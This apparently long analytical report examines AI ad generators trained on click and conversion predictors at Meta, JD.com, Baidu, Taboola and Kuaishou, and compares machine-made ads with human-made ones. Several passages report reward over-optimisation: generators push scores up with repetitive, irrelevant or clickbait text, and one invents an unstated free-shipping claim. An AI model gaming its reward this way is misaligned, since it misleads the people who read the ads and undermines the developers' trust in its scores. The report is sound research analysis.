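Some flawed predictors cause no decline. A predictor that overestimates every headline's click rate by the same amount still ranks the headlines perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a decline depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages. It cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, depending on the conditions, the true response can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

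Developers can also retrain the predictor on people's responses to the new outputs. This slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A large platform is well placed to do this because its users constantly supply new clicks. Companies already optimise generated advertisements against click models, but Jung and An say that using a model like theirs as a reward model is untested. Their accuracy figures come entirely from headlines that people wrote, so they don't measure the predictor's accuracy on headlines that a generator has optimised against it.

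## How is a generator trained on clicks?

In early 2024 Meta tested AdLlama, a language model it had trained to write advertisements people would click on. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta built it. AdLlama works inside the tool that advertisers use to create Facebook ads. An advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to a bookshop, and the model suggests rewritten versions, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five texts for one ad, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best.

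The tool first appeared in November 2023 with a simpler model. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate examples of rewritten ads. A larger language model wrote the first examples, and contractors later added more, following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question". A model trained this way learns what a good ad is supposed to look like, but not which ads people click on.

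### From past ads to a reward model

Facebook advertisers could already run several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience. These ads were good training data because a model can't do well on them just by learning which topics are popular. The same is true of Jung and An's headlines for the same article. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They made about 7 million pairs of texts from the same ad, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

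They then trained a reward model to give each text *y* for an ad *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two options, turns the scores of two texts into the probability that the first one wins:

*P*(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.8, the first text has a 60 percent chance of winning. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training minimises −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the actual winner. That value is 0.51 if the first text won and 0.91 if the second did. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

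The reward model picked the winner in about 57 percent of new pairs. Jung and An achieved 86.5 percent on headlines, but they tested only clearly separated pairs. Many of Meta's winners may have won by luck. If two texts have true click rates of 3 and 3.3 percent and each is shown 2,000 times, the better text will have the higher measured rate only about 71 percent of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore seem wrong on about 29 percent of such pairs. The delivery system also shows texts more often when they are doing well, so the two texts may not have reached quite the same people.

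If predicted and measured click rates are normally distributed, 57 percent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between them.

### The training objective

The last stage was reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model in small steps to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL(*π*, *π*₀) − *α* length(*y*)

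- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for the new text.
- KL(*π*, *π*₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training, *π*, and the imitation model it started from, *π*₀. This term penalises drift away from normal ad text, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.
- length(*y*) is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and *α* is the penalty for each. Jiang and colleagues added this term because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

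In the mathematically ideal result of this training, each text's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^((*r* − *α* length)/*β*), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose *α* is 0.01, text A scores 1.2 with 60 tokens, and text B scores 1.0 with 30 tokens. After the length penalty, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7. If *β* is 0.1, training makes B 2.7 times as likely relative to A as it was before. If *β* is 0.02, the factor is 148. Unlike in best-of-*n* selection, the factor has no upper limit, because a developer can keep lowering *β*.

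Even a weak reward model can be useful. Suppose the measured click rates of texts for the same ad have a standard deviation of 15 percent of their average, and training raises the average reward model score by two standard deviations. If the correlation between scores and click rates is 0.22, the click rate should rise by 0.22 × 2 × 15, or about 6.6 percent. The 15 percent and the two standard deviations are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reward model judges the trained model's texts as accurately as it judges human-written ones.

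That assumption fails if training goes on too long. Jiang and colleagues found that, despite the two penalties, the score kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings to decide which version of the model to keep.

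### The test on Facebook

The A/B test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. It then compared click rates in Facebook's mobile feed for all the ads each advertiser created during the test that were meant to get an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 percent higher than those without it, roughly 3.3 percent instead of 3.1 (*p* = 0.03). This estimate adjusts for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.44 percent with AdLlama and 3.04 percent without, which is 13 percent higher. The standard error of the adjusted estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 13 percent, so the true gain could be tiny or about twice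 the estimate.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because the delivery system had more texts to choose from. Going from four texts to five raises the expected click rate of the best one by 0.13 spreads. If the spread among texts for one ad is 10 percent of the average click rate, the extra choice adds at most 1.3 percent to clicks, and most of the gain must come from better texts. If the spread is 30 percent, as in the earlier headline example, the extra choice could add 4 percent.

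Both groups had a language model, so the test doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. It also doesn't measure the click rate of AdLlama's texts alone, because advertisers chose which suggestions to run, sometimes edited them, and also ran their own texts. If many advertisers ignored the tool, the effect on the ads that used it was larger than 6.7 percent. AdLlama did not write different texts for different viewers, so the gain did not come from tailoring.

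The test also doesn't show whether the extra clicks were good for anyone. Meta would have preferred to train on conversions, meaning purchases and other results that advertisers want, but these are so rare that the data would have been much noisier. Meta didn't ask readers whether they were glad they had clicked.

### Other ways to learn from responses

*Causal Alignment* (Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, 2024) trained language models on A/B test results to write email subject lines. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025), these subject lines had a higher click rate than human-written ones. Meta's test did not include a comparison with human writers, but Jiang and colleagues group the email study with smaller experiments involving a few thousand participants.

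Many organisations have records of clicks but no A/B tests. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* warns that a model trained on such records can learn misleading correlations, because outside events affect both the content and the response. For example, if a newspaper uses more urgent headlines during an election and readership rises at the same time, the model may learn that urgency attracts readers, even if the election caused the rise. The paper proposes a correction. Pairs of texts from the same ad largely avoid the problem.

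In *Generative Explore-Exploit*, Senel, Fetahu and colleagues (2024) left the model unchanged because continual retraining is so expensive. They used a language model as an optimiser, giving it feedback on earlier outputs so that it could write new ones in response. Their system suggested questions for users to click on in two domains, online shopping and general knowledge. It built on questions that had done well, but also tried different ones to discover preferences it would otherwise miss. The click rate rose over repeated rounds, and trying different questions proved essential. The clicks were simulated, so the result shows that the loop can find what simulated users like. The system is a small example of the method Karpathy suggested when he wrote that improving prompts alone might be enough.

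Images require an extra step. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. A language model that accepts images as input writes a description of a background for a product photograph, and an image generator then adds that background around the product. Chen and colleagues trained only the language model, because changing the description affected the image far more than adjusting the image generator did.

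Their reward model compared two pictures of the same product and picked the one with the higher click rate 58.6 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general models from 2024, did about as well as a coin toss. The system wrote two descriptions for each product, made both images and asked the reward model which would win. It then used direct preference optimisation, which needs only the winner and the loser. This method rearranges the ideal solution given above. If training multiplies a text's probability by a factor that depends on its score, the score can be recovered from the change in probability:

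score = *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every text written for one product, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can therefore put these implied scores into the formula and train the generator on pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

In *One Size, Many Fits* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues, some of them at JD.com, extended this to groups of users. For each product, the system sorts people into at most five groups, based on attributes such as age, gender and location and how these interact with the product. In one of their examples, gender matters most for pictures of smartphones and age for pictures of shoes. The generator makes a different image for each group, and the reward model predicts which image that group will click on. The system tailors images to large groups instead of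 individuals because, according to Lu and colleagues, fully individual training is too expensive for a platform with millions of users.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has trained generators on both conversions and clicks. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write search ads predicted to get many conversions per showing. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write longer ad descriptions in several drafts. Between drafts, other language models check whether the text is informative and whether the advertiser's web page supports its claims, and explain what to fix.

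### How large the gains are

All of these results come from live traffic:

| Source | Trained generator | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook ad text | Imitation model | 6.7% in click rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Product images | Same generator before click training | 7.4% in click rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Product images, added to ads | Ads without these images | 2% in click rate |
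| Lu and colleagues | Product images for each group | Same generator before click training | 5.5% in click rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Search ad text | Older language model | 9.2% in conversions per showing |
| Wei and colleagues | Search ad descriptions | Existing ad system | 0.74% in ad revenue |

The largest gains come from comparisons with another generator, and they depend heavily on which one. At Baidu, a model trained only by imitating good ads already gained 5.25 percent over the same older model, so reinforcement learning on predicted conversions improved on the imitation-trained model by about 3.7 percent.

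The gains also vary between tests of the same method. Chen and colleagues' images gained 7.4 percent in their one-week test, but only 3.4 percent when Lu and colleagues used the method as a baseline on 10,000 products. In that second test, Lu and colleagues' images for groups had a click rate of 1.54 percent, compared with 1.51 percent for Chen and colleagues' method and 1.48 percent for a version of Lu and colleagues' system without group information. Tailoring to groups seems to have added between 2 and 4 percent. Lu and colleagues give no margin of error, and they didn't show anyone another group's image for comparison.

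The two smallest gains are the most relevant to what generation adds to selection, because in both cases the new content joined a system that already chose among many alternatives. Adding the generated images to JD.com's ads raised the click rate by 2 percent over more than 60 million showings. At Baidu, a single ad could already have thousands of combinations of title, description and image, and a ranking model picked one for each viewer. The new generator replaced an older source and supplied two descriptions per ad, and revenue rose by 0.74 percent (confidence interval 0.13 to 1.40 percent). Revenue and clicks are different measures, but both results fit the earlier calculation that a few more candidates add little to an already large pool.

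### Constraints on the reward

None of these companies trains its generator on clicks or conversions alone. Baidu's reward for search ads also includes checks for relevance, factual errors, misleading claims and repetitive phrases. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains a model to suggest searches, weights predicted clicks at 40 percent and compliance with a set of quality rules at 60 percent.

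Wang and colleagues tested training without most of these checks. When they rewarded only length and format, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128 percent after 150 training steps. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450 percent, but a quality score covering accuracy, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and the texts became much more alike. With all the constraints in place, the quality score was 0.94, but the predicted conversion rate was only 0.203 percent. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), removing the constraints that keep headlines faithful to the story raised the predicted click score by 12 percent.

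Some of the lost text quality is easy to recognise as clickbait. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that ordinary training on headline tests increased the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. In a more subtle case, Baidu's description writer included free shipping in its first draft of an ad for electric pianos, though the advertiser had never mentioned it. The checking model flagged the claim, and the next draft omitted it. On average, the last round of checking raised the share of descriptions that matched the advertiser's page from 80 to 87 percent and lowered the predicted click rate only from 12.5 to 12.4 percent.

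These sacrifices are all measured in predicted responses, and a predictor may be overestimating how well the unconstrained texts would do. At JD.com, the constraint appears to have helped. Training on clicks alone reduced the share of images whose background suited the product from 84 to 60 percent, because the generator could learn that sporty backgrounds attract clicks for running shoes and then use those backgrounds for cosmetics. Chen and colleagues added a second training term that made each description more likely with the right product than with a wrong one. To create the wrong product, they hid three-quarters of the product picture or swapped in another product's details. Adding this term kept the share of suitable backgrounds at 80 percent.

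In live traffic, the constrained generator gained 7.4 percent and the one trained on clicks alone gained 5.7 percent. Professionals had removed mismatched images before the test, so the comparison doesn't show how shoppers would have responded to them. In the digital products category, the generator trained on clicks alone did better, gaining 5.8 percent compared with 3.2 percent for the constrained one.

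### Continuous training

AdLlama learned from a single batch of past data. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, so that it could follow trends and try formats that no advertiser had used. No platform appears to have reported training a generator continuously on each day's engagement.

Baidu's description generator comes closest to learning from clicks as they arrive, but Wei and colleagues describe daily updates only for its click predictor, which learns from new search logs each day, starting from the previous day's version. The generator was trained on a sample of 1 million past records. It writes descriptions in advance, in batches that the ad system stores until it needs them. Another part of the system writes titles in real time for high-value traffic only, which doesn't require the model to learn in real time.

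Retraining every day looks feasible for a large company. The final, click-driven stage of Chen and colleagues' training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and the version for groups took 50. Both used a reward model to avoid waiting for real clicks. Wang and colleagues' training processed 1,440 texts at each step, or 216,000 over 150 steps. Collecting real clicks on that many texts would take 432 million showings if each text were shown 2,000 times, the minimum Meta required for its training data. That is about seven times as many showings as in JD.com's A/B test. A generator could learn from fewer showings per text, but the feedback would be noisier. The platform would also have to show its users many poor ads, and each step would have to wait for clicks from the previous step. The feedback loop of seconds that Khraishi and colleagues envisage would therefore have to rely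 mostly on predicted responses or on changes to the prompt.

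## Do machine-made ads get more clicks than human-made ones?

In three field studies of advertising, generated images did anywhere from about as well as human-made ones to 50 percent better, depending on how they were chosen and which human-made images they competed with. Meta's test of AdLlama couldn't show whether a generator makes better ads than people do, because it compared two language models.

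### Sibling ads on Taboola

Taboola is an American company that places ads on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave advertisers a free tool that uses the image model Stable Diffusion 2 to generate several images from a written prompt and lets the advertiser pick. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared these images with the ones advertisers had uploaded themselves, using Taboola's records from June to August 2023.

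Advertisers may use AI for their better or worse campaigns, so Exner and colleagues looked for sibling ads, which the same advertiser launched on the same day, in the same campaign and for the same product. In each group, some ads had an AI image and others had a human-made one. When one sibling stopped running, the researchers ignored later results from the others, because advertisers keep good ads running longer. This left 1,186 groups of about four ads each, and one in four of the ads had an AI image.

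Across all the groups, AI images had a click rate of 0.76 percent, 17 percent higher than the 0.65 percent for human-made images. But these averages mix strong and weak campaigns. Suppose every ad in campaign A has a click rate of 1 percent and every ad in campaign B 0.5 percent, whoever made the image. If AI images get 60 percent of their showings in campaign A and human-made images only 30 percent, AI images average 0.8 percent and human-made images 0.65 percent, although the images are equally good.

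When Exner and colleagues compared siblings only with each other, AI images no longer had a lead. They drew about 7 percent fewer clicks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 19 percent fewer to 6 percent more. Adjusting for the ad's price, wording and visual features such as contrast changed the estimate to 4 percent fewer, which was also not reliably different from zero. The first estimate is probably the better guide, because generators change contrast.

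Published accounts differ widely on the size of this study. The 16 billion showings in the abstract cover all 305,121 English-language ads on Taboola during the period, most of which had no AI-made sibling. The sibling comparison uses 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, with 370 million showings and 2.5 million clicks. In January 2026 Taboola announced the results with a third set of figures, which PPC Land reported as hundreds of thousands of ads, more than 500 million showings and 3 million clicks. The number of ads fits the full dataset, but the showings and clicks are much closer to those in the sibling comparison. Taboola has an interest in the result, since it offers the tool and, according to AdNews, commissioned the study.

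### Images that pass for human-made

Taboola didn't tell viewers which images were generated, but some viewers may have guessed. Exner and colleagues asked five people to rate each image from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters mistook a quarter of the human-made images for AI and failed to identify 59 percent of the AI images.

| | Didn't look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
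|---|---|---|
| AI image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These are raw click rates, but the pattern also appeared among sibling ads. An AI image that looked definitely human-made drew an estimated 33 percent more clicks than a human-made image with the same rating. An AI image that looked definitely AI-made drew about 21 percent fewer clicks than a human-made image with the same rating. The average AI image was near the middle of the scale, which explains why there was no overall difference.

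Exner and colleagues attribute the penalty for looking AI-made to people's dislike of AI. But the images raters took for AI may just have been worse pictures, with garish colours or garbled text. The human-made images that looked like AI had the lowest click rate, which fits either explanation. The overall penalty remained after adjustment for visual features, but those features don't include everything that makes a picture bad.

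An advertiser could ask a few people to rate a batch of generated images, then discard those that look artificial. Newer generators also produce fewer such images. When Exner and colleagues remade 48 of the images with 2024 models, the new versions looked less artificial on average, though they still varied widely.

### Creating an ad and editing one

*The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that ads made entirely by AI did better than experts' ads, but experts' ads edited by AI did not. Lee and colleagues later added a field test on Google's display network, which places banners across websites and apps. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) gives the results, and MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment* describes the design.

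The human-made ads came from a beauty retailer's past campaigns. The researchers used Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E to make two kinds of ads to compare with them. In the edited ads, the generator added a face, a natural scene or an artistic filter but kept the original layout. In the created ads, it produced a new picture from a written prompt, sometimes with new packaging for the product. All the versions ran as paid ads for four months.

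The AI-created ads had a click rate up to 19 percent higher than the human-made ones, while the AI-edited ads showed no significant gain. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* gives the underlying rates as 4.44 and 3.73 percent, from 105,999 showings and 4,026 clicks across ten conditions. If the showings were split equally and each rate came from one condition, each rate would be based on only 400 to 500 clicks, and the data would be compatible with a true gain of 4 to 36 percent. If the rates pooled several conditions, that range would be narrower.

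Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the generator had. Laboratory participants found the edited ads less realistic, perhaps because a new background didn't fit the old layout. They found the created ads more emotionally engaging and easier to take in.

When AI also designed the packaging, the click rate rose by about another 15 percent. That gain is harder to use, because an advertiser would have to sell the product in the new packaging or mislead people about what they were buying.

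### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues also tested ads with a label disclosing the use of AI. Labelled AI ads got 31.5 percent fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones, as The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains. The figure is usually summarised as the effect of disclosure, but it also includes any difference between the ads themselves.

According to Dataïads, the labelled ads had an estimated click rate of 2.56 percent. If a created ad would have reached 4.44 percent without the label, the label reduced its clicks by 42 percent. For an edited ad that would have done no better than the human original without the label, the reduction would be close to 31 percent.

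A machine-created ad would then do better than a human-made one if the advertiser hid its origin, and worse if the advertiser disclosed it. The earlier argument that labels don't change what creators earn relied on the assumption that platforms treat labelled and unlabelled content alike, but viewers may treat them differently if they notice the label.

The penalty may depend on the kind of ad. *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two experiments by Choi and Magee at the University of Mississippi that used emotional video ads. Disclosing the use of AI could make the ads seem eerier and less effective, but the reaction was weaker when people could see why the campaign needed AI. In the university's own account (Ole Miss, 2026), Choi gives the example of a campaign that offers each customer a personal experience that would otherwise be impossible.

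### Learning which images get clicks

The Taboola tool and Lee and colleagues' created ads did not learn from clicks. The system in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, does. It produced landscape backgrounds for an outdoor-activities company's ads on Instagram. Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in their *Online Appendix*, explain the search:

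1. The system describes each image by 304 numbers, 48 for the layout (where the sky, trees and water go) and 256 for the style.
2. One predictor uses these numbers to estimate the click rate, and another estimates whether the company's managers would accept the image as suitable for the brand.
3. The system keeps 128 versions of each predictor, all plausible given the results so far. It follows each version's gradient to find that version's favourite image.
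4. Where the favourites differ, nobody yet knows which images are best. The system picks the next batch of test images to reduce this uncertainty as much as possible.
5. New results update the predictors, and the process repeats for nine trials.

The search settled on one region of possible layouts but kept exploring styles. The brand's standards ruled out many of the images with the highest predicted click rates, because few of them were among those that managers were most likely to accept.

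INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) gives the results of the live test:

| Source of images | Average click rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| System trained on clicks | 0.98% | 0.26 points |
| AI optimised only for looks | 0.78% | 0.41 points |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31 points |

The system trained on clicks averaged 51 percent above the designer. The AI that optimised only for looks was 20 percent above the designer, and the trained system was 26 percent above that AI. So about half of the advantage came from learning what people click on, and the rest required no click data. This split is rough because the two AI systems may have differed in other ways.

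INFORMS also reports that the system beat the designer's batch in 99.59 percent of samples. This is strong evidence that the system's images did better than this designer's, but we can't conclude much from it about designers in general.

Eighteen months later, the company ran the system's images again during a busy booking season, without retraining the system. The images had a click rate of 3.38 percent, compared with 3.24 percent for the company's current human-designed campaign. INFORMS takes this as confirmation that what the system had learned had lasted. The images clearly still drew clicks, so their earlier success was probably not just due to novelty. But their lead had fallen from 51 percent to 4 percent. Each set of ads would need to be shown about 125,000 times to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

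The smaller lead doesn't prove that the images had aged. They were compared with different human-made ads, and people in booking season may click on almost any holiday ad. To measure ageing, the company would have had to run the original designer's images again alongside the system's.

### Why 3,000 consumers favoured the human ads

A 2026 survey test of 3,000 American consumers by Syracuse University and the market research firm Ipsos reached the opposite result. Peruta (2026) reports on the study in *Research: AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones*, and Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives the details.

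The researchers took one existing ad from each of ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. They used only ads from before 2021 to rule out AI involvement. AI then made a new ad from each original's brief, the document that sets out a campaign's aims and message. According to longform.social's *Why AI can't match human creative work* (2026), Google's Gemini received the briefs and OpenAI's Sora generated the videos, with no human intervention.

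On an index that Ipsos uses to predict short-term sales, the human ads averaged 11 points above the benchmark and the AI ads averaged 5 points below it. AI did best with simple briefs about a product and worst with briefs that called for storytelling or emotion. Dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the gap, because only 13 percent of viewers were at least somewhat confident that an AI ad was AI-made, and the same share believed this about the human ads.

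Ipsos predicted sales from a survey of people who watched whole ads, while the field studies counted clicks on pictures. People can click on a picture without wanting the product, and a good film ad can persuade them to buy cereal even if it has nothing to click on.

Surveys give mixed results. Lee and colleagues' laboratory participants also preferred the AI-created ads. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose model-written ads over human-written ones 59.1 percent of the time when both used general persuasion principles such as authority and scarcity. However, MarketingNews' *Las imágenes publicitarias creadas con IA generan menos intención de compra* (2026) reports three experiments in which people were less inclined to buy after seeing AI images than human-made ones, though the result depended on the product.

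The production method probably explains more of the disagreement. Syracuse's AI ads came from a pipeline that had no data on viewers' responses, whereas Daviet and Nishimura's images came from nine rounds of feedback. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes another image generator trained on consumers' reactions. Its ads often did at least as well as human-made ones, but they fell short for products that had to surprise viewers to get noticed. Video is also harder to generate well than a still picture, especially if it has to tell a story.

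The human ads were also stronger competition. Ten well-known brands had paid professionals to make them, and they scored well above the benchmark. If the benchmark represents a typical ad, the AI ads were only slightly worse than typical. Some respondents may also have recognised the older human ads, which could have raised those ads' scores. Although 3,000 people can rate 20 ads quite precisely, ten pairs are too few to show how other brands' ads would have compared.

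### The average ad and the best one

| Source | Generated ads | Human-made ads | Result for the generated ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exner and colleagues | Advertisers' picks from Taboola's tool | Siblings in the same campaign | No reliable difference in clicks |
| Lee and colleagues | Researchers' ads from prompts | A retailer's past ads | Up to 19% more clicks |
| Daviet and Nishimura | Images from a search trained on clicks | One designer's batch | 51% more clicks |
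| Daviet and Nishimura, 18 months later | The same system, not retrained | The company's current campaign | 4% more clicks |
| Peruta | Videos from a brief, without feedback | Well-known brands' ads | 16 points lower on a sales index |

These all compare averages. A recommender or ad platform doesn't show people the average item in its pool, so the relevant comparison for selection is with the best human-made ads.

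The Instagram figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that the designer and the system each supplied ten images, click rates were normally distributed, and the standard deviations reflected real differences. The designer's best image would then have a click rate of about 1.13 percent, above the system's average of 0.98 percent, and the system's best would have about 1.38 percent. The system's lead would be 22 percent between the best images, compared with 51 percent between the averages. The designer would need about 70 images to match the system's best of ten. Some of the spread must be chance, so the true figures would be less favourable to the designer. Still, modest testing among human-made images could make up for much of the difference in averages.

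The human-made ads in several of these studies had not been through such a search. In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) described generated advertising as capable of "superhuman effectiveness". Their field test of 173,000 impressions compared AI-generated banners with stock photographs, which were not made for the campaign.

The Taboola data include some more experienced advertisers, known as arbitrage advertisers, who pay for clicks to a page that carries other, more profitable ads and so need cheap clicks in large numbers. They got significantly fewer clicks with AI images than with human-made ones, while small and inexperienced advertisers gained relatively more from AI. Exner and colleagues suggest that the arbitrage advertisers had already refined their human-made ads through constant testing. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the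 image generator dates from 2022. But the explanation fits the small gains at JD.com and Baidu, where the systems already chose among many alternatives before generated content was added.

None of the field studies in the table tailored images to individual viewers, unlike the test of personalised WhatsApp videos in Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*

### Extra clicks and exploits

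None of the field studies asked people who clicked whether they were glad they had. Much of what set the successful images apart sounds like ordinary attractiveness. Taboola's AI images scored higher for aesthetics and more often had large faces, and Lee and colleagues' created ads were easier to take in. Someone who clicks on an ad for a walking holiday because the mountain in it looks beautiful may be happy with the holiday.

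If AI images got clicks by misleading people, fewer of those clicks should lead to purchases. Exner and colleagues checked this for Taboola campaigns aimed at sales and found no significant difference between AI and human-made images. The confidence interval runs from about 5 percent fewer purchases per click for AI images to 46 percent more, so a large drop is unlikely. But AI images had not brought extra clicks on average, and buyers can also regret their purchases.

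The sibling comparison would also miss any exploit in the words. Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues' slides for *AI in disguise* include examples of siblings that share a caption, such as "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" If that line tricks people into clicking, it does so under both images.

The disclosure penalty suggests that some people click on an AI-made ad only because they don't know its origin. They might object if they found out, which would bring those clicks closer to the definition of an exploit. But they might equally be happy with the shampoo and not care that AI made the ad. An ad that shows AI-designed packaging the retailer doesn't use is a stronger case of an exploit, because it gets clicks by showing a product that nobody can buy.

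## Can a platform generate a video for each viewer?

The field studies that compared generated ads with human-made ones showed every viewer the same images. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has built a system called Recommendation-as-Generation that comes closer to individual content. It predicts people's interests from what they have watched and generates video ads to match. Cheng and colleagues tested it on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, and believe it is the first system on this scale to combine recommendation with personalised video generation. However, it makes a video for each predicted interest rather than for each person, so everyone with that interest can see the same one.

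### From viewing history to video

Kuaishou produces an ad in five steps:

1. A model describes every existing video twice, once for its content, such as the objects and topics in it, and once for its style, such as its rhythm and atmosphere. The system combines each description with the video itself to compute a separate semantic ID.
2. The recommendation model takes a viewer's age, gender, region, type of phone and past behaviour, and predicts the content and style IDs of videos that person will want.
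3. A language model with 8 billion parameters turns the predicted IDs into shot instructions, which specify the scenes, camera movements and pacing. For an ad, it also receives information about the product. It learned to do this by imitating scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos.
4. A larger language model plays three roles in turn. It plans the pictures, then the speech and music, then the subtitles, effects and invitation to buy. It uses other tools to produce the footage and sound, and goes through at most two rounds of checking and revision.
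5. The platform records how viewers respond and uses the results in training.

Separate IDs for content and style let the system keep a topic while changing how the video presents it. They also make different items less likely to receive the same code. In a test with four tables of codes for each description, this happened 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for an earlier Kuaishou method.

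The recommendation model trains continuously on new views, clicks and purchases, while the models that plan the videos get only periodic updates. The tools that generate the footage come already trained, so feedback changes only the planning models. Like JD.com, Kuaishou trains the model that produces instructions for the image or video generator, whereas Karpathy imagined adjusting a video network directly to raise watch time.

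### Rewarding clicks within limits

The reward for a candidate video is

*R* = *F* − *λ*₁ max(0, *τ*₁ − *A*) − *λ*₂ max(0, *τ*₂ − *Q*)

- *F* is the feedback score. It adds real clicks, likes, saves and purchases to the engagement that Kuaishou's ranking models predict, because real responses are too rare and too slow to train on alone.
- *A* measures how well the video matches the predicted interest, and *τ*₁ is the minimum acceptable match.
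- *Q* measures production quality, including the pictures, sound and effects, and *τ*₂ is the minimum acceptable quality.
- *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the size of the penalty for missing each minimum.

A video's score is its feedback score, minus a penalty if it matches the interest too poorly and another if it is too badly made. Once the video meets both minimums, its score depends only on feedback.

Suppose two videos match the viewer's interest well enough, the minimum quality is 70 and *λ*₂ is 0.2. Video A has a feedback score of 5 and a quality of 72, so its reward is 5. Video B has a feedback score of 6 but a quality of 60, so its reward is 6 − 0.2 × 10, or 4. Training makes videos like A more likely. If *λ*₂ were 0.05, B would have the higher reward, 5.5. The software adjusts the penalties during training according to how far the videos fall short of the minimums.

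Cheng and colleagues set each minimum score for the models that produce the video 1.1 standard deviations above the average from before reward training. If the scores are normally distributed, about one in seven of the earlier videos would have met any given minimum.

These standards are demanding, but neither measures whether viewers are glad they watched. An ad that opens with a vague threat to a baby's health could match a parent's interests, look professional and get many clicks. Cheng and colleagues also had language models grade finished videos out of 100, separately from training. Up to 25 points were for attractiveness, which included opening hooks based on suspense or a customer's "pain-point" and the urgency of the invitation to buy. The scale would give some attention exploits a good mark, although honest advertisers use these techniques too.

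### How much revenue generation added

Kuaishou tested the system in its advertising business and compared the revenue with that from two recommenders that chose only existing videos. The older one scored items in the usual way, and the newer one predicted semantic IDs.

| System | Revenue gain over the older recommender | Revenue gain over the newer recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recommender | 3.53% | – |
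| Newer recommender with separate content and style IDs | 4.46% | 0.90% |
| Full system, including generated videos | 5.46% | 1.87% |

Cheng and colleagues credit the whole 1.87 percent to personalised generation. But nearly half of that gain appeared when the newer recommender got better IDs and still chose only existing videos. If its revenue was 100, better IDs raised it to 100.90 and the full system to 101.87. The full system therefore added

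101.87/100.90 − 1 = 0.96%

The comparison with the older recommender gives the same answer, since 105.46/104.46 is also 1.0096.

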